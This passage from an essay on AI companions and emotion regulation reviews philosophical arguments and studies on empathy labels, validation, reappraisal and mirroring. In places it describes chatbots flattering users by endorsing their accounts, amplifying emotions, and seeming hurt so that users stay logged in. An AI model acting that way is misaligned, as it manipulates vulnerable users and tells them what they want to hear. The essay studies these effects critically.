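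Facchin and Zanotti could reply that the chatbot chooses none of this, since it is either following instructions or malfunctioning. But parents also try to correct a rude child, and that doesn't show that the child had no choice. Calling the chatbot's rudeness merely a malfunction assumes that it has no aims or preferences of its own. The contrast about rules therefore depends on the contrast about experience and adds little to it.

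The clearest remaining difference is the makers' control. Parents can ground a teenager and take away her phone, but they cannot remove her ability to socialise. Replika's maker removed one of its chatbot's abilities with a software update, though it later restored that ability for longtime users. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o overnight and brought it back as an option within days. The contrast isn't absolute, because surgeons have forcibly altered people too, as the Reddit user's remark about a lobotomy suggests. But a company can alter a chatbot for every customer at once, as routine maintenance. A user can avoid the company's control by running an openly available model on her own computer, but then she can alter it herself.

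Facchin and Zanotti attribute the thinness to what people want from these systems. To affect users emotionally, a companion must behave somewhat like a person, and users must stop noticing that it has no feelings. Facchin and Zanotti call this second condition emotional transparency. Yet people also want a tool that they can control and that has no goals of its own.

### Partners in affective coordination

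Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, argue that social robots can be partners in an emotional exchange rather than mere "emotional regulators" like stuffed toys or comfort food. Their argument relies on a different theory of emotion from that of Gross, who, like most psychologists, treats an emotion as something an individual has. Damiano and Dumouchel start from what they call affective coordination, in which people continuously adjust to each other's tone, posture and gestures, mostly without noticing. Through these adjustments, people settle how they are disposed to act towards each other, including whether they want to do anything together at all. In their view, an emotion is a moment that stands out in this process, such as a sudden reversal. Joan's sadness is roughly like her being taller than her brother, a property of hers that she could not have independently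 of anyone else.

On this theory, it is useful to ask whether a robot and a person can coordinate, which researchers can test one robot at a time. Some engineers already design robots to do this, using what they call an affective loop. The robot's sensors register a person's expression, its software selects an expression that fits, the person responds, and the involvement grows step by step. Damiano and Dumouchel think many existing robots reproduce key parts of human coordination, though within narrow limits.

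They wrote about robots, but the theory fits Joan's chat quite well. She types that she is furious. A sympathetic reply makes her manager's behaviour seem worse, her next message is angrier, and the model generates a reply to suit it. Unlike a diary, the chatbot responds to what she writes, so how angry she is after ten minutes depends on its replies as well as her messages.

One objection is that a robot has no emotions to return, any more than a puppet does. Damiano and Dumouchel answer that their claim is about the role a robot plays in the interaction and leaves open what the robot is. That is a fair answer about the effect on the person. But they define coordination as a process in which each party helps to determine the other's intentions. If Joan snaps at her friend, the friend may decide to end the call. If she snaps at a chatbot, its next output changes, but whether that involves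 any intention towards her is in dispute. Damiano and Dumouchel write that such exchanges change dispositions in users and "sometimes also in the robots themselves". One can accept that Joan and the chatbot affect each other, and that this shapes her anger, without accepting that the chatbot is a partner.

Damiano and Dumouchel also have an ethical reason for taking exchanges with robots seriously. If affection towards a robot is fake, violence towards one would seem to be fake too, and critics who dismiss the relationship can say little about sex robots designed to simulate rape. Damiano and Dumouchel would rather study how each kind of robot affects the way its users behave. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't require robots to be partners. Leuenberger, for example, worries about what the habit of being cruel to a companion may do to the user.

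### Why a companion may not be a friend

Companies often market these systems as friends, and many users see them that way. Lott and Hasselberger argue that nobody can be friends with one. They accept the usual reason, that software does not care about anyone, but defenders of such friendships have answered it. The roboticist Kate Darling compares robots to pets and points out that people can care about things that do not care back, while the bioethicist Nancy Jecker defends an "e-friendship" of one-sided affection. Lott and Hasselberger therefore also argue that a person cannot sensibly be a friend *to* a chatbot.

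Friends care about each other's good for its own sake, which makes sense only if the other has a good of its own. Lott and Hasselberger illustrate this by comparing a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But a car's good condition depends on what people want cars for, while a camel's heart and lungs would keep it alive even if nobody had ever thought of riding one. Even someone who polishes a vintage car because it is beautiful isn't doing it for the car's sake. On this view, a chatbot is like the car. It is in good condition when it does what people built it to do, and it has no further good that a user could care about for its sake.

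Lott and Hasselberger consider the objection that users love the character and not the software. They use the example of an imaginary program, Lamentbot, which plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise responding. If a virus made the character cheerful, the character would be better off but the program would be broken, so what is good for the character differs from what is good for the software. They reply that the character is also a tool, because its makers gave it its traits to serve human needs. A user might grow fond of it as readers do of a character in a novel, but its good would then be fictional.

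The argument works well against Jecker, who says that people do not want harm to come to a robot friend but does not explain what would count as harm for the robot itself. It is weaker where Lott and Hasselberger infer from a thing's purpose that it has no good of its own. Breeders have produced dogs for company, and a dog still has its own good. Lott and Hasselberger agree, because a dog is alive, but then being alive decides the question rather than the purpose. They also admit that they have no full account of what has a good of its own, and they leave open whether societies and sculptures do. If an AI system had pleasant and unpleasant experiences, things could go badly for it whatever its makers wanted. So the argument against friendship relies on much the same assumption about experience as the argument for thin agency.

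Lott and Hasselberger also claim that a technological cure for loneliness is a contradiction, because only genuine friendship can truly solve loneliness and no tool can be a friend. But we need experiments, not a definition of friendship, to find out whether a tool can make people less lonely.

### What the label explains about Joan's evening

Joan mainly wanted to stop being angry, and a chatbot can help with that without being her friend. This is unsurprising if the chatbot is an artifact. Calling it an artifact also directs attention to the people responsible for it. If it gives her terrible advice, she can ask who built it and for what purpose. Hanging up on a person mid-conversation would be rude, but if no one is there to be hurt, she can close the app whenever she likes.

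The label is less helpful for describing who is in control. Saying that Joan "uses" the chatbot makes it sound like the diary, where she decides what comes next. She decides what to type in the chat, but the reply may offer an explanation of her manager's behaviour that she had not considered, or move the conversation from the meeting to her whole career. In that respect the chatbot is closer to the friend, whose help also depends on how the friend replies.

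The difference is even clearer if the chatbot starts the conversation. Suppose that by Thursday Joan has stopped thinking about the rebuke, but the chatbot sends a notification asking how things are going with her manager, and she feels the shame again. The chatbot was an affective artifact by any of the definitions on Tuesday, because she opened it to feel better. It also changed her feelings on Thursday, but she was not using it for anything then.

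## Being comforted by something known not to feel

The notification on Thursday reads as if someone had been wondering how Joan was. If a colleague asked, she would say that nobody had, and that a software timer had triggered it. She might still be a little touched. Other users describe the same mixture. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) mentions Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She said she does not believe Leo is real, "but the effects that he has on my life are real".

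Being comforted by something known not to feel is puzzling because sympathy seems to comfort people by showing them that somebody minds what has happened to them. If Joan thinks that nobody minds, reading "that sounds awful" on a screen should comfort her no more than reading it on a mug.

### Emotional transparency

Facchin and Zanotti explain this comfort through emotional transparency, in which the machine's lack of feeling fades from the user's attention. A user typing to a chatbot stops thinking about its lack of feeling, without coming to believe that it is upset on her behalf. Facchin and Zanotti also imagine someone who tells an AI friend that he has lost his job and cannot see how to pay the rent. The AI explains why a salary is important and lists ways to save on groceries. The tips may be sound, but they remind him that he is talking to a machine.

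An emotionally transparent chatbot is like a clean window, which people look through without noticing. The word "transparency" is confusing here because people also use it for ease of use and for disclosure. A chatbot is easy to use if Joan can type without thinking about how it works. One that returned an error whenever she left out a slash would probably make her angrier. But ease of use does not guarantee emotional transparency, since the chatbot with the grocery tips was easy to use. Disclosure means telling users that they are dealing with an AI system and making sure they understand what it can and cannot do.

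Facchin and Zanotti argue that emotional transparency conflicts with disclosure. Under European guidelines on trustworthy AI, users should be aware of a system's capabilities and limits, but a companion comforts people partly by letting them forget one of those limits. They leave open whether a companion could meet both demands.

Whether a chatbot can be both emotionally transparent and properly disclosed depends on what it means to be "aware" of what the chatbot is. Joan knows her manager's surname all day without thinking about it. If she can be aware of what the chatbot is in the same way, and only has to answer correctly when asked, the chatbot can be both. The two conflict if she must keep the fact in mind, and some disclosure laws move in that direction by requiring reminders during long conversations.

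Remembering that a companion is a machine can also be part of its appeal. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which draws on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, reports that users liked the systems' constant availability and unlimited tolerance as well as the emotional resonance of the conversations. Joan could complain about her manager for a third evening without feeling that she was imposing, but only if she remembered that nobody was getting tired of listening. So some of the comfort seems to depend on an awareness that the companion is a machine, even though, according to Facchin and Zanotti, this awareness has to fade.

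### Comfort as make-believe

The philosophers Joel Krueger and Tom Roberts explain the comfort differently. In their view, known as fictionalism, people who talk to a chatbot take part in a kind of make-believe, as readers of novels do.

The idea comes from Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, which Voinea and colleagues summarise. Children playing doctor may use a cup as a stethoscope. The cup is a prop, and the rules of the game determine what is true within the game. A novel is also a prop. Within Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, Prince Myshkin has epilepsy, although he never existed. Someone watching a horror film about snakes can feel something very like fear without believing a snake is in the cinema. With a chatbot, the text on the screen is the prop. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) used this idea to solve a problem about language. According to widely accepted theories, a chatbot's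 output should be meaningless because the chatbot doesn't intend to communicate anything, yet people find meaning in it. In the game, Joan can treat "that sounds awful" as a friend's remark.

Krueger and Roberts do not think that users must consciously pretend. Someone who says "you're welcome" to a supermarket checkout acts as if a person had thanked her, without deciding to imagine anything. They also suggest that people invest more emotion in an artificial agent the more they imagine it having a life of its own between conversations, as sitcom viewers imagine the characters carrying on with their lives between episodes. The Thursday notification would encourage this by making the chatbot seem to have been thinking about Joan since Tuesday. Unlike a novel, the fiction is also partly about Joan. Krueger and Roberts compare this to a video game in which a character treats the player differently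 after a betrayal.

Some users describe their experience this way. One woman whom Voinea and colleagues quote compared having a chatbot partner to reading romance books. Fictionalism also explains why people treat these systems casually. According to the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, which describes a more recent study by Roberts, people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory and do not worry that it is bored while they are away. This seems true of Joan. It fits less well with the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, though people also protest over fiction, as readers did when Arthur Conan Doyle killed Sherlock Holmes.

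### Users who forget the game, or never knew of it

Critics of empathetic chatbots fear that people who respond to them as persons become vulnerable to emotional dependence, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion. In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin (2025) accept that fictionalism, the view that users are only playing, offers insight into these interactions, but argue that it does not resolve the ethical concerns. Krueger and Roberts would not necessarily disagree. They stay neutral on whether such attachments are good, and suggest that companies may owe a special duty of care to people who come to depend on a chatbot after a bereavement or a health scare.

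An older example supports Friend and Goffin. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men, although its readers presumably knew that Werther was a character. Voinea and colleagues, who are fictionalists themselves, think AI companies are more responsible for foreseeable harm than Goethe was, since they can monitor and change a chatbot after releasing it. They also describe chatbots as "leaky" fiction. Unlike a novel, which has chapters and an ending, a chatbot can send Joan messages at any hour, often about her actual life, in a window much like the one she uses to text her friends.

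Suppose a man starts talking to an invented character as a joke. A year later he turns down a weekend away with friends because she would be lonely, though he would agree, if pressed, that she is a program. A fictionalist could say that he is deeply absorbed in the game. But Krueger and Roberts allow make-believe to be unreflective, which makes it hard to tell him apart from someone who half believes it, because both would type the same messages. His behaviour is also unlike a filmgoer's. Blatter and Weber-Guskar (2023), in *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots*, point out that some people's emotions towards robots move them to act as ordinary emotions do, whereas someone frightened by a film usually stays in his seat. There is reason to worry about the man whether or not he is still playing. If he is, he gave up a weekend with his friends for a game, and if he isn't,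 fictionalism no longer describes him.

Both explanations work for Joan because she knows what she is talking to. They would not fit a woman with dementia who takes Paro, the robot seal, for a live animal and worries about whether anyone has fed it. On Walton's theory, a player must at least regard herself as subject to the rules of the game, and this woman does not know that there is a game. Emotional transparency does not describe her either, because the fact that Paro is a robot cannot fade from her attention if she does not grasp it. Her comfort isn't puzzling, since she feels what many people would feel with a seal pup on their lap. On some days she may know that Paro is a robot and enjoy it as a toy.

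### The deception argument

The computer scientists Amanda and Noel Sharkey argued in 2021 that social robots can deceive people, and that this is sometimes wrong. Applied to companions in general, the argument runs as follows:

1. A companion behaves as if it had feelings, such as concern for its user.
2. It has no such feelings.
3. Its behaviour leads people to believe that it does.
4. Causing a false belief in this way is deception, even if nobody intended it.
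5. Deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society.
6. These false beliefs do harm people, for example when a family trusts a robot to care for someone and visits less.

It follows that making or supplying such a companion is wrong, at least where the harm occurs.

Companions behave as if they had feelings. It is plausible that they have none, but this is unproven, as with the argument about thin agency. Sharkey and Sharkey focus on the one who is deceived to argue that deception does not require intention. One animal, for instance, can mislead another without meaning to. This matters for companions because a company can sincerely say that it never meant to fool anyone.

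The obvious objection is that someone who knows the facts is not deceived. Joan does not believe the chatbot is concerned about her, so it has not caused the false belief the argument requires. Character.AI even displays a warning at the message box that everything its characters say is made up.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who wrote about robot deception in 2021, describes a kind of deception that the objection does not cover. A user may know perfectly well what the device is and still be deceived, because at a subconscious level they "cannot help reacting to it as if it is real". Facchin and Zanotti think this usually happens with affective artificial agents.

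Sætra is probably right about the reaction, but "deception" is a doubtful name for it. In a familiar optical illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but she is no longer deceived about their lengths. If an involuntary reaction were enough for deception, every horror film would deceive its audience. Such a reaction can still give someone else influence over the user. For example, she might stay for another half an hour because her companion seems hurt that she wants to log off. The objection would then be to how the company uses her reaction, and it would apply even if she had no false beliefs.

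People who know that a companion has no feelings can still have other false beliefs about it. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that people overestimate what a robot can do as well as what it feels. Joan may know that the chatbot has no feelings and still take its agreement as evidence that her manager was unfair, though it might equally have agreed with him. A notice that she is talking to an AI would not correct that mistake.

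The argument applies most directly to the woman with dementia, because she does have the false belief, and Paro's appearance and behaviour helped cause it. Whether this harms her is still disputed. If she is calmer and her family visits as often as before, it is hard to say what she has lost, unless being mistaken about her situation is bad for her in itself. If the care home uses Paro as a reason to leave her alone for longer, Sharkey and Sharkey's objection is much stronger.

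### Whether a one-sided relationship can be good

Suppose Joan is not deceived and the chatbot becomes a regular part of her evenings. Many people would still feel that something was wrong. In *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* (2021), the philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar examines the reasons for this intuition, including the claims that the attached person deceives herself and that the relationship is not mutual, and concludes that they are weaker than they first appear.

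People who can feel something without holding the false belief, as Joan can, are not deceiving themselves. The relationship is not mutual, but that alone does not make it bad. People love poets who died centuries ago, and parents love newborns who cannot yet care about them in return. This defence is compatible with Lott and Hasselberger's argument that nobody can be friends with a chatbot, because a relationship can be worth having without being a friendship.

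Answering the objections to a one-sided relationship does not show that it is good, however. Whether it is good depends partly on how it affects the person over months, what she would otherwise have done with her evenings, and what she wants from it. Joan mainly wants to calm down, and perhaps to understand what happened in the meeting. Someone else may want to matter to somebody, and a relationship in which nobody cares about him cannot give him that, even if the conversation is pleasant.

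### Experiments that change only the label

Researchers can estimate how much of the benefit depends on a caring sender by giving people the same message and changing only what they are told about who wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, did this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply. Those who thought a human had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants also thought less of a reply labelled as human if they suspected that AI had helped to write it.

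The effect was smaller and less consistent when people judged advice meant for someone else. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and labelled them regardless of who had written them. They chose the texts that earlier readers had thought most human. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on any rating. But they had already excluded 288 people who could not correctly recall their instructions, which suggests that the label was easy to miss.

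Festor and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 500 participants and showed the label on every page. People told that an AI had written the advice rated its overall quality 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.91 among those told that a human had. This gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. When the label was less prominent, the gap had been only about 0.17 points. The increase roughly fits the idea of emotional transparency, since people who keep seeing that the author is a machine should find it harder to forget. The comparison is only suggestive, because other details also changed between the experiments.

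The label also lowered ratings of emotional empathy, from 3.41 to 3.08. Participants were rating whether the author seemed to "experience similar emotions or situations" to the person receiving the advice. If an AI feels nothing, a lower score is more accurate and need not reflect prejudice against AI. Surprisingly, people told that an AI wrote the advice still gave an average score near the middle of the scale. By Festor and colleagues' strict standard, the label had no significant effect on whether the author seemed to detect the person's emotional state or to be motivated to engage with it.

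In the same experiment, the wording mattered about twice as much as the label. Participants rated GPT-4's advice about half a standard deviation higher in quality than the human advice, whichever label it carried. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compares ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with physicians' and reports large effects of both the real and the supposed author. Answers seemed most empathic when ChatGPT had written them but people believed that a physician had.

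*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which AI replies generally seemed more supportive than human ones, but people felt less heard if they believed that an AI had replied. When the replies were labelled accurately, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

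People who know whether a human or an AI will reply tend to choose the human, even though they may rate the AI's reply more highly. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, ran four studies with truthful labels. In the most realistic one, 148 adults described situations from their own lives and chose who should respond to each. They chose a human 58% of the time, but rated the AI's replies about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for how heard they felt. The human replies came from strangers recruited online, so the result is weak evidence of how the AI would compare with Joan's friend. The study also cannot isolate the effect of the label, because the messages differed.

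Participants in all four studies also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, or may not have considered that empathy requires no effort from an AI. Either explanation would fit emotional transparency, since these participants knew it was an AI when they chose it.

Labels seem to matter less when a message is an argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about policy shifted people's views by almost ten points on a 100-point scale. The shift was only about one point smaller when the messages were labeled as AI-written than when they were labeled as human-written. That difference was not statistically significant, even though nearly everyone believed the AI label. Unlike an argument, which can be equally good whoever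 makes it, a message of sympathy is worth less if the sender feels none.

The same may be true of feeling understood. If Joan wants a reply that shows an understanding of why the audience upset her more than the lateness did, she can judge that from the words, and knowing that a chatbot wrote them should matter little. It should matter more if she wants someone to share her humiliation, as Rubin and colleagues found with replies that emphasised shared feeling. Some of the relief may not depend on the listener. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an experiment in which people talked about their emotions for 25 minutes and benefited whether they believed they were talking to a person or to a chatbot.

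## How talking to a chatbot changes a feeling

People who say a chatbot helped them calm down may have used it in different ways. One person rants about a colleague, another asks whether a text message sounded rude, and a third spends the evening exploring a haunted house with an invented character. Each of these could improve the person's mood for a different reason, or make it worse.

### What users do in these conversations

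Venting comes up often. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed about 5,400 posts from Reddit forums on subjects such as AI companions, mental health and religion. One writer had cried to an AI character during a depressive spell and felt comforted, until the chatbot switched to standard crisis messages, which felt impersonal and made things worse. Others vented to a chatbot because they did not want to burden their friends. Venting fits the last point in Gross's process model, where people alter their emotional response.

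Other people want reassurance. *Beyond Judgment* (Sharmin and Ratna, 2026) surveyed 107 mothers and pregnant women, recruited mainly through Facebook groups. Some asked chatbots about childcare late at night, or when they felt guilty, because they expected criticism from the people around them. More than half still valued human warmth more. An answer such as "many babies wake at that age" works by reinterpretation: the night is just as tiring, but the mother may no longer see it as a sign of bad mothering. Asking a chatbot for another view of a quarrel also invites reinterpretation, so it belongs at the same point in the model.

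People also use chatbots to prepare for hard conversations, which is a way of changing the situation. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 young Americans with mild to moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. One participant told a chatbot how a particular person usually reacted to important discussions, then asked for wording that would not upset them and a way to end the conversation if necessary. The interviews mostly covered what participants would want from a responsible chatbot, so they are better evidence of what appeals to people than of what people usually do.

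Games and role-play direct attention away from a feeling. One of the Reddit writers, who worked odd hours and came home to nobody, began to look forward to inventing little adventures on Character.AI. But role-play can also include the problem. Another writer imagined the characters finding them in the middle of something difficult and helping them through it, which is more like acting out being comforted.

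These accounts show the range of uses but not how common each one is, because people who post in such forums are unlikely to be typical. The uses also overlap. In the survey in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, people used chatbots both to ease acute discomfort and to reflect more deeply on their experiences, and one conversation could easily do both.

### Putting the feeling into words

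Suppose Joan types that she had an awful day, and the chatbot replies, "I'm sorry. Which part of it keeps coming back to you?" To answer, she has to pick one moment, and she settles on her colleagues staring at their laptops while her manager spoke. Then she has to name what she felt, which was embarrassment more than anger. A specific moment and feeling are easier to think about than an awful day. Writing in a diary could have helped her identify them too, but she would have had to think of the question herself.

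Questions like this may explain much of the sense of being understood. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people a companion program for 14 days. The program asked about an event, acknowledged the feeling and then suggested something to do or think. Participants mostly felt understood, but this was almost unrelated to how accurately the program had estimated their emotions. They never saw the numerical estimates. In interviews, many credited the follow-up questions. One said the program could identify a feeling and its cause even when she had no words for the feeling.

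A chatbot can also supply the wrong words for a feeling. Eight of the 19 described times when the program recognised the kind of feeling but misjudged its strength. One woman said it took her emotions "way too extreme", so she began to soften her wording. If the chatbot calls Joan's embarrassment humiliation, she may start to remember the meeting as humiliating.

Two experiments suggest that a chatbot's replies bring some relief beyond that of telling the story. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review, describes one by Hu and colleagues in which young adults both vented to a chatbot and wrote in a journal. When they were fairly worked up, venting to the chatbot reduced their negative feelings more than journaling did.

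The other experiment predates today's language-model companions. *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion* (De Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas, 2020) describes an experiment in which 128 people were made to feel left out on a fake social media site, where each participant got one "like" and the other profiles averaged four. Half then discussed the experience with Rose, a scripted chatbot with an animated face and a voice, mostly by picking answers from menus. The other half answered the same questions on a form that only thanked them. Afterwards the Rose group rated their mood at 3.77 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.45 for the others. The difference is modest, and both averages were below neutral.

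The researchers wanted to show that social support helped beyond the benefit of sharing the experience. But Rose differed from the form in several ways, as they acknowledge. It had a face and a voice, and it began with small talk and a joke. It also told people whose profiles had gone unliked not to take it personally, because the others had surely been distracted. That is a reappraisal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sympathy from the effect of a less hurtful explanation.

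### Validation and reappraisal

Joan may be upset about the meeting and also suspect that she is overreacting. Validation deals with the suspicion. The chatbot might reply, "Most people would be upset if their manager told them off in front of the whole team." Joan no longer has to defend her right to be upset, which may leave her readier to think about the meeting itself. The chatbot hasn't taken a position on whether the manager had a point. If it said, "He had no business speaking to you like that," it would also be accepting her account of what happened and who was to blame.

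A chatbot can encourage reappraisal by offering a new interpretation. It might reply, "He may have been worried about his own deadline. He criticised one report, not all your work." If Joan finds this believable, the rebuke will seem less threatening and she will have less reason to feel angry or ashamed. If she doesn't, she may feel dismissed and end up more upset.

The alternative is to ask questions and let the person find the interpretation. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, tried this with 100 employees of a technology company. They instructed their chatbot not to offer its own interpretations. It first asked what had happened, which part was most troubling, what the person was thinking and feeling, and what they did or avoided as a result. It then asked whether the event justified such strong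 feelings, and how seeing it as a challenge instead of a threat might change their response. The researchers put these questions last because it is hard to re-examine an interpretation before spelling it out. Stress about the situation fell by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The study had no comparison group, so the employees might have improved as much by writing about the problem.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared people who had a single chatbot session with people who only completed the assessments. The chatbot had people recall a painful belief about their break-up, offered an interpretation that contradicted it, and checked whether their emotional response had shifted. A week later, they were less distressed than the comparison group, and a smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. This is good evidence that the session helped, but weaker evidence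 that the new interpretation was the reason, because the comparison group had no conversation.

In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih tested what validation adds to reappraisal, using a situation much like Joan's. They asked 1,208 employed Americans to describe a recent incident at work that had made them angry, and then to discuss it in messages with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4o, instructed to help them rethink the incident. For about half of them, it was also instructed to validate and share their feelings. The conversation helped participants more if Li and Shih had told them their partner was human, in line with the other experiments on labels.

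Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, anger fell by 1.18 points on a seven-point scale with validation and by 0.92 without it. This gap is small, a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, and validation made no significant difference to negative feelings in general.

Most of the drop in anger therefore happened without validation, but the experiment can't show that reappraisal caused it, because everyone had a conversation that included reappraisal. Some of the anger might have faded anyway while people typed the story and waited half a minute or more for each reply. The validation was also quite effusive. Li and Shih's sample replies include "I feel concerned too", and their instructions called for exclamation marks. The small extra benefit may have come from this show of shared feeling rather than from telling people that their anger made sense.

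### Practical advice

The unresolved problem is part of what bothers Joan. The chatbot might reply, "Send him the finished report tonight, and ask for ten minutes on Thursday to talk about how he raised it." Having a next step may ease her worry even before she takes it. If she sends the report and the talk goes well, the situation itself improves, which neither validation nor a new interpretation could achieve alone.

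The best evidence for this mechanism comes from *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, a series of four studies comparing comforting messages by language models and by people. In the first study (279 participants), the models' messages largely used the same strategies as people's. In the second (309), the models' messages improved people's feelings more and seemed more supportive. In the third (196), how supportive a message seemed predicted improvement, but whether it acknowledged the person's emotion did not. The fourth (188) traced the models' advantage to actionable support, meaning specific steps the person could take.

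This is consistent with the result on anger. If both sets of messages contained plenty of validation, it could help without explaining why one set did better. The models' advantage is also narrow. People trying to write something comforting may not think to include a plan, and they might do about as well as the models if someone suggested it.

Advice has to fit the person's circumstances. When Quan and colleagues asked participants whether they had tried an earlier suggestion, 24 of the 44 answers described trying it with a good result. Other suggestions were useless. The program recommended a solitary leisure activity to someone in a conflict with another person, and she thought this would only make things worse. Good advice can also come too early. One participant said, "sometimes you just want something to listen to you".

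### Distraction and role-play

The chatbot might instead reply, "Shall we take turns setting crossword clues until one of us gives up?" While Joan is working on a clue, she pays less attention to the meeting, and her anger has time to subside. The game doesn't resolve anything with her manager. That hardly matters if it is eleven at night and she needs to sleep, but it matters more if she plays every evening and never speaks to her manager about the rebuke.

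Role-play can distract her in the same way, or it can help her practice for the meeting. If the chatbot plays her manager and objects to everything she says, she thinks about the meeting even harder, and she may feel worse for ten minutes but better on Thursday.

There is little direct evidence comparing distraction with the other mechanisms. Quan and colleagues' program chose among four of Gross's five processes, and participants rated how pleasant they felt before and after each conversation. On a nine-point scale, the average gain was 0.67 points when the program suggested changing the situation, 0.59 for reinterpreting it, 0.45 for altering the response and 0.37 for directing attention. With 19 people, these differences could easily be due to chance. The program also chose a strategy partly by how strong the feeling was and how much control the person had over the problem, so even a clearly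 larger gain might only reflect easier cases.

### Mirroring and counter-regulation

Chatbot replies that give the same advice can differ in emotional tone. When a user is angry, the chatbot can mirror the anger ("I'm furious just reading this!") or acknowledge it while steering the user towards a calmer state ("That sounds infuriating. Let's take it slowly"). The second approach is called counter-regulation.

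In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied whether companion chatbots mirror users' emotions. They used a program to score messages for eight emotions in more than 30,000 conversations, which users had posted on Reddit as screenshots in 2022 and 2023. The chatbots' replies tended to match the emotion in the user's previous message. When that message scored very high for an emotion, the replies also scored higher than usual for it. Chu and colleagues conclude that chatbots both mirror and amplify users' emotions.

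There is strong evidence that the chatbots mirrored users' emotions, but "amplify" does not fit anger well, because the chatbots expressed less anger than users did. Their replies also expressed less disgust, and more joy and optimism. When a user's anger score rose, the chatbot's rose by only about a tenth as much, compared with a third as much for joy. Mildly angry replies could still make a user angrier if each one prompted a stronger message, but Chu and colleagues did not measure how users felt afterwards. Most of the screenshots also show only a few messages, and the researchers point out that people tend to post sensational exchanges.

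A small survey suggests that a chatbot helps more by balancing a user's emotions (counter-regulation) than by sharing them. *Emotional Coregulation in Close Relationships with AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 48 people who had a friendship or romance with ChatGPT or Replika. They reported both kinds of exchange and said they felt better after conversations. Counter-regulation was a key factor in how much better they felt, but how human-like the AI seemed did not predict the improvement. Everyone answered only once and from memory, however, and people who had ended up calmer may have credited the chatbot for it.

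Mirroring isn't necessarily harmful. Li and Shih's validating chatbot had instructions to match the intensity of people's feelings, and their anger fell slightly more. But that chatbot was also helping them rethink the incident. If Joan's chatbot only mirrored her, nothing in the conversation would give her a reason to calm down.

### Support that keeps a feeling going

Joan writes that her manager humiliated her. The chatbot replies, "That's awful. Has he done this before?" She remembers two other occasions, and it asks how those made her feel. Every message is kind, and each question helps her put something into words, but after half an hour she has a case against her manager and is angrier than when she started. When friends sincerely support each other but keep going over the same trouble, psychologists call it co-rumination. The questions that helped Joan earlier led her to a more exact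 feeling or a next step, while these only give her more to be angry about.

A chatbot can also keep a feeling going by agreeing too readily. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) say a supportive reply can soothe, for example by validating the feeling; reframe, by offering another view; or endorse, by agreeing with the person's account of what caused the trouble and who was in the wrong. They had GPT-5.6 answer each of 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies.

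When the model played a friend or a therapist, its replies were more soothing than its ordinary ones. As a friend, it agreed with the writer's explanation of events more often and suggested other ways of seeing them less often, while as a therapist it did the reverse. The two roles differed in how often they agreed by 13 percentage points. The agreement was mostly calm and rarely heated. It was more common in replies to people who were venting, which is when a person may be least inclined to question their own account.

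This matters for companion apps, which often offer users a friend. Chi and colleagues looked only at first replies and did not measure anyone's mood, so they haven't shown that endorsement makes people feel worse. Endorsement is also sometimes right. If Joan's manager shouts at someone every week, a chatbot that kept suggesting he meant well would not help her. But the chatbot has only her account to go on. A later question is how habitual agreement affects people's relationships.

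Repeated reassurance is a different problem. Suppose Joan asks a chatbot whether she is about to lose her job, and it replies that one late report is very unlikely to lead to that. She feels better. An hour later she thinks of something she forgot to mention, and asks again. Each answer brings relief, but it may also teach her to deal with doubts by asking about them, so she never finds out that the doubt would have faded by itself. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which is about people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, includes one account of going back to a chatbot for reassurance "even when I've told myself to stop". A friend would probably notice if Joan asked the same question a fourth time and mention it, and developers could train a chatbot to do the same.

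### What a rating straight after a conversation can show

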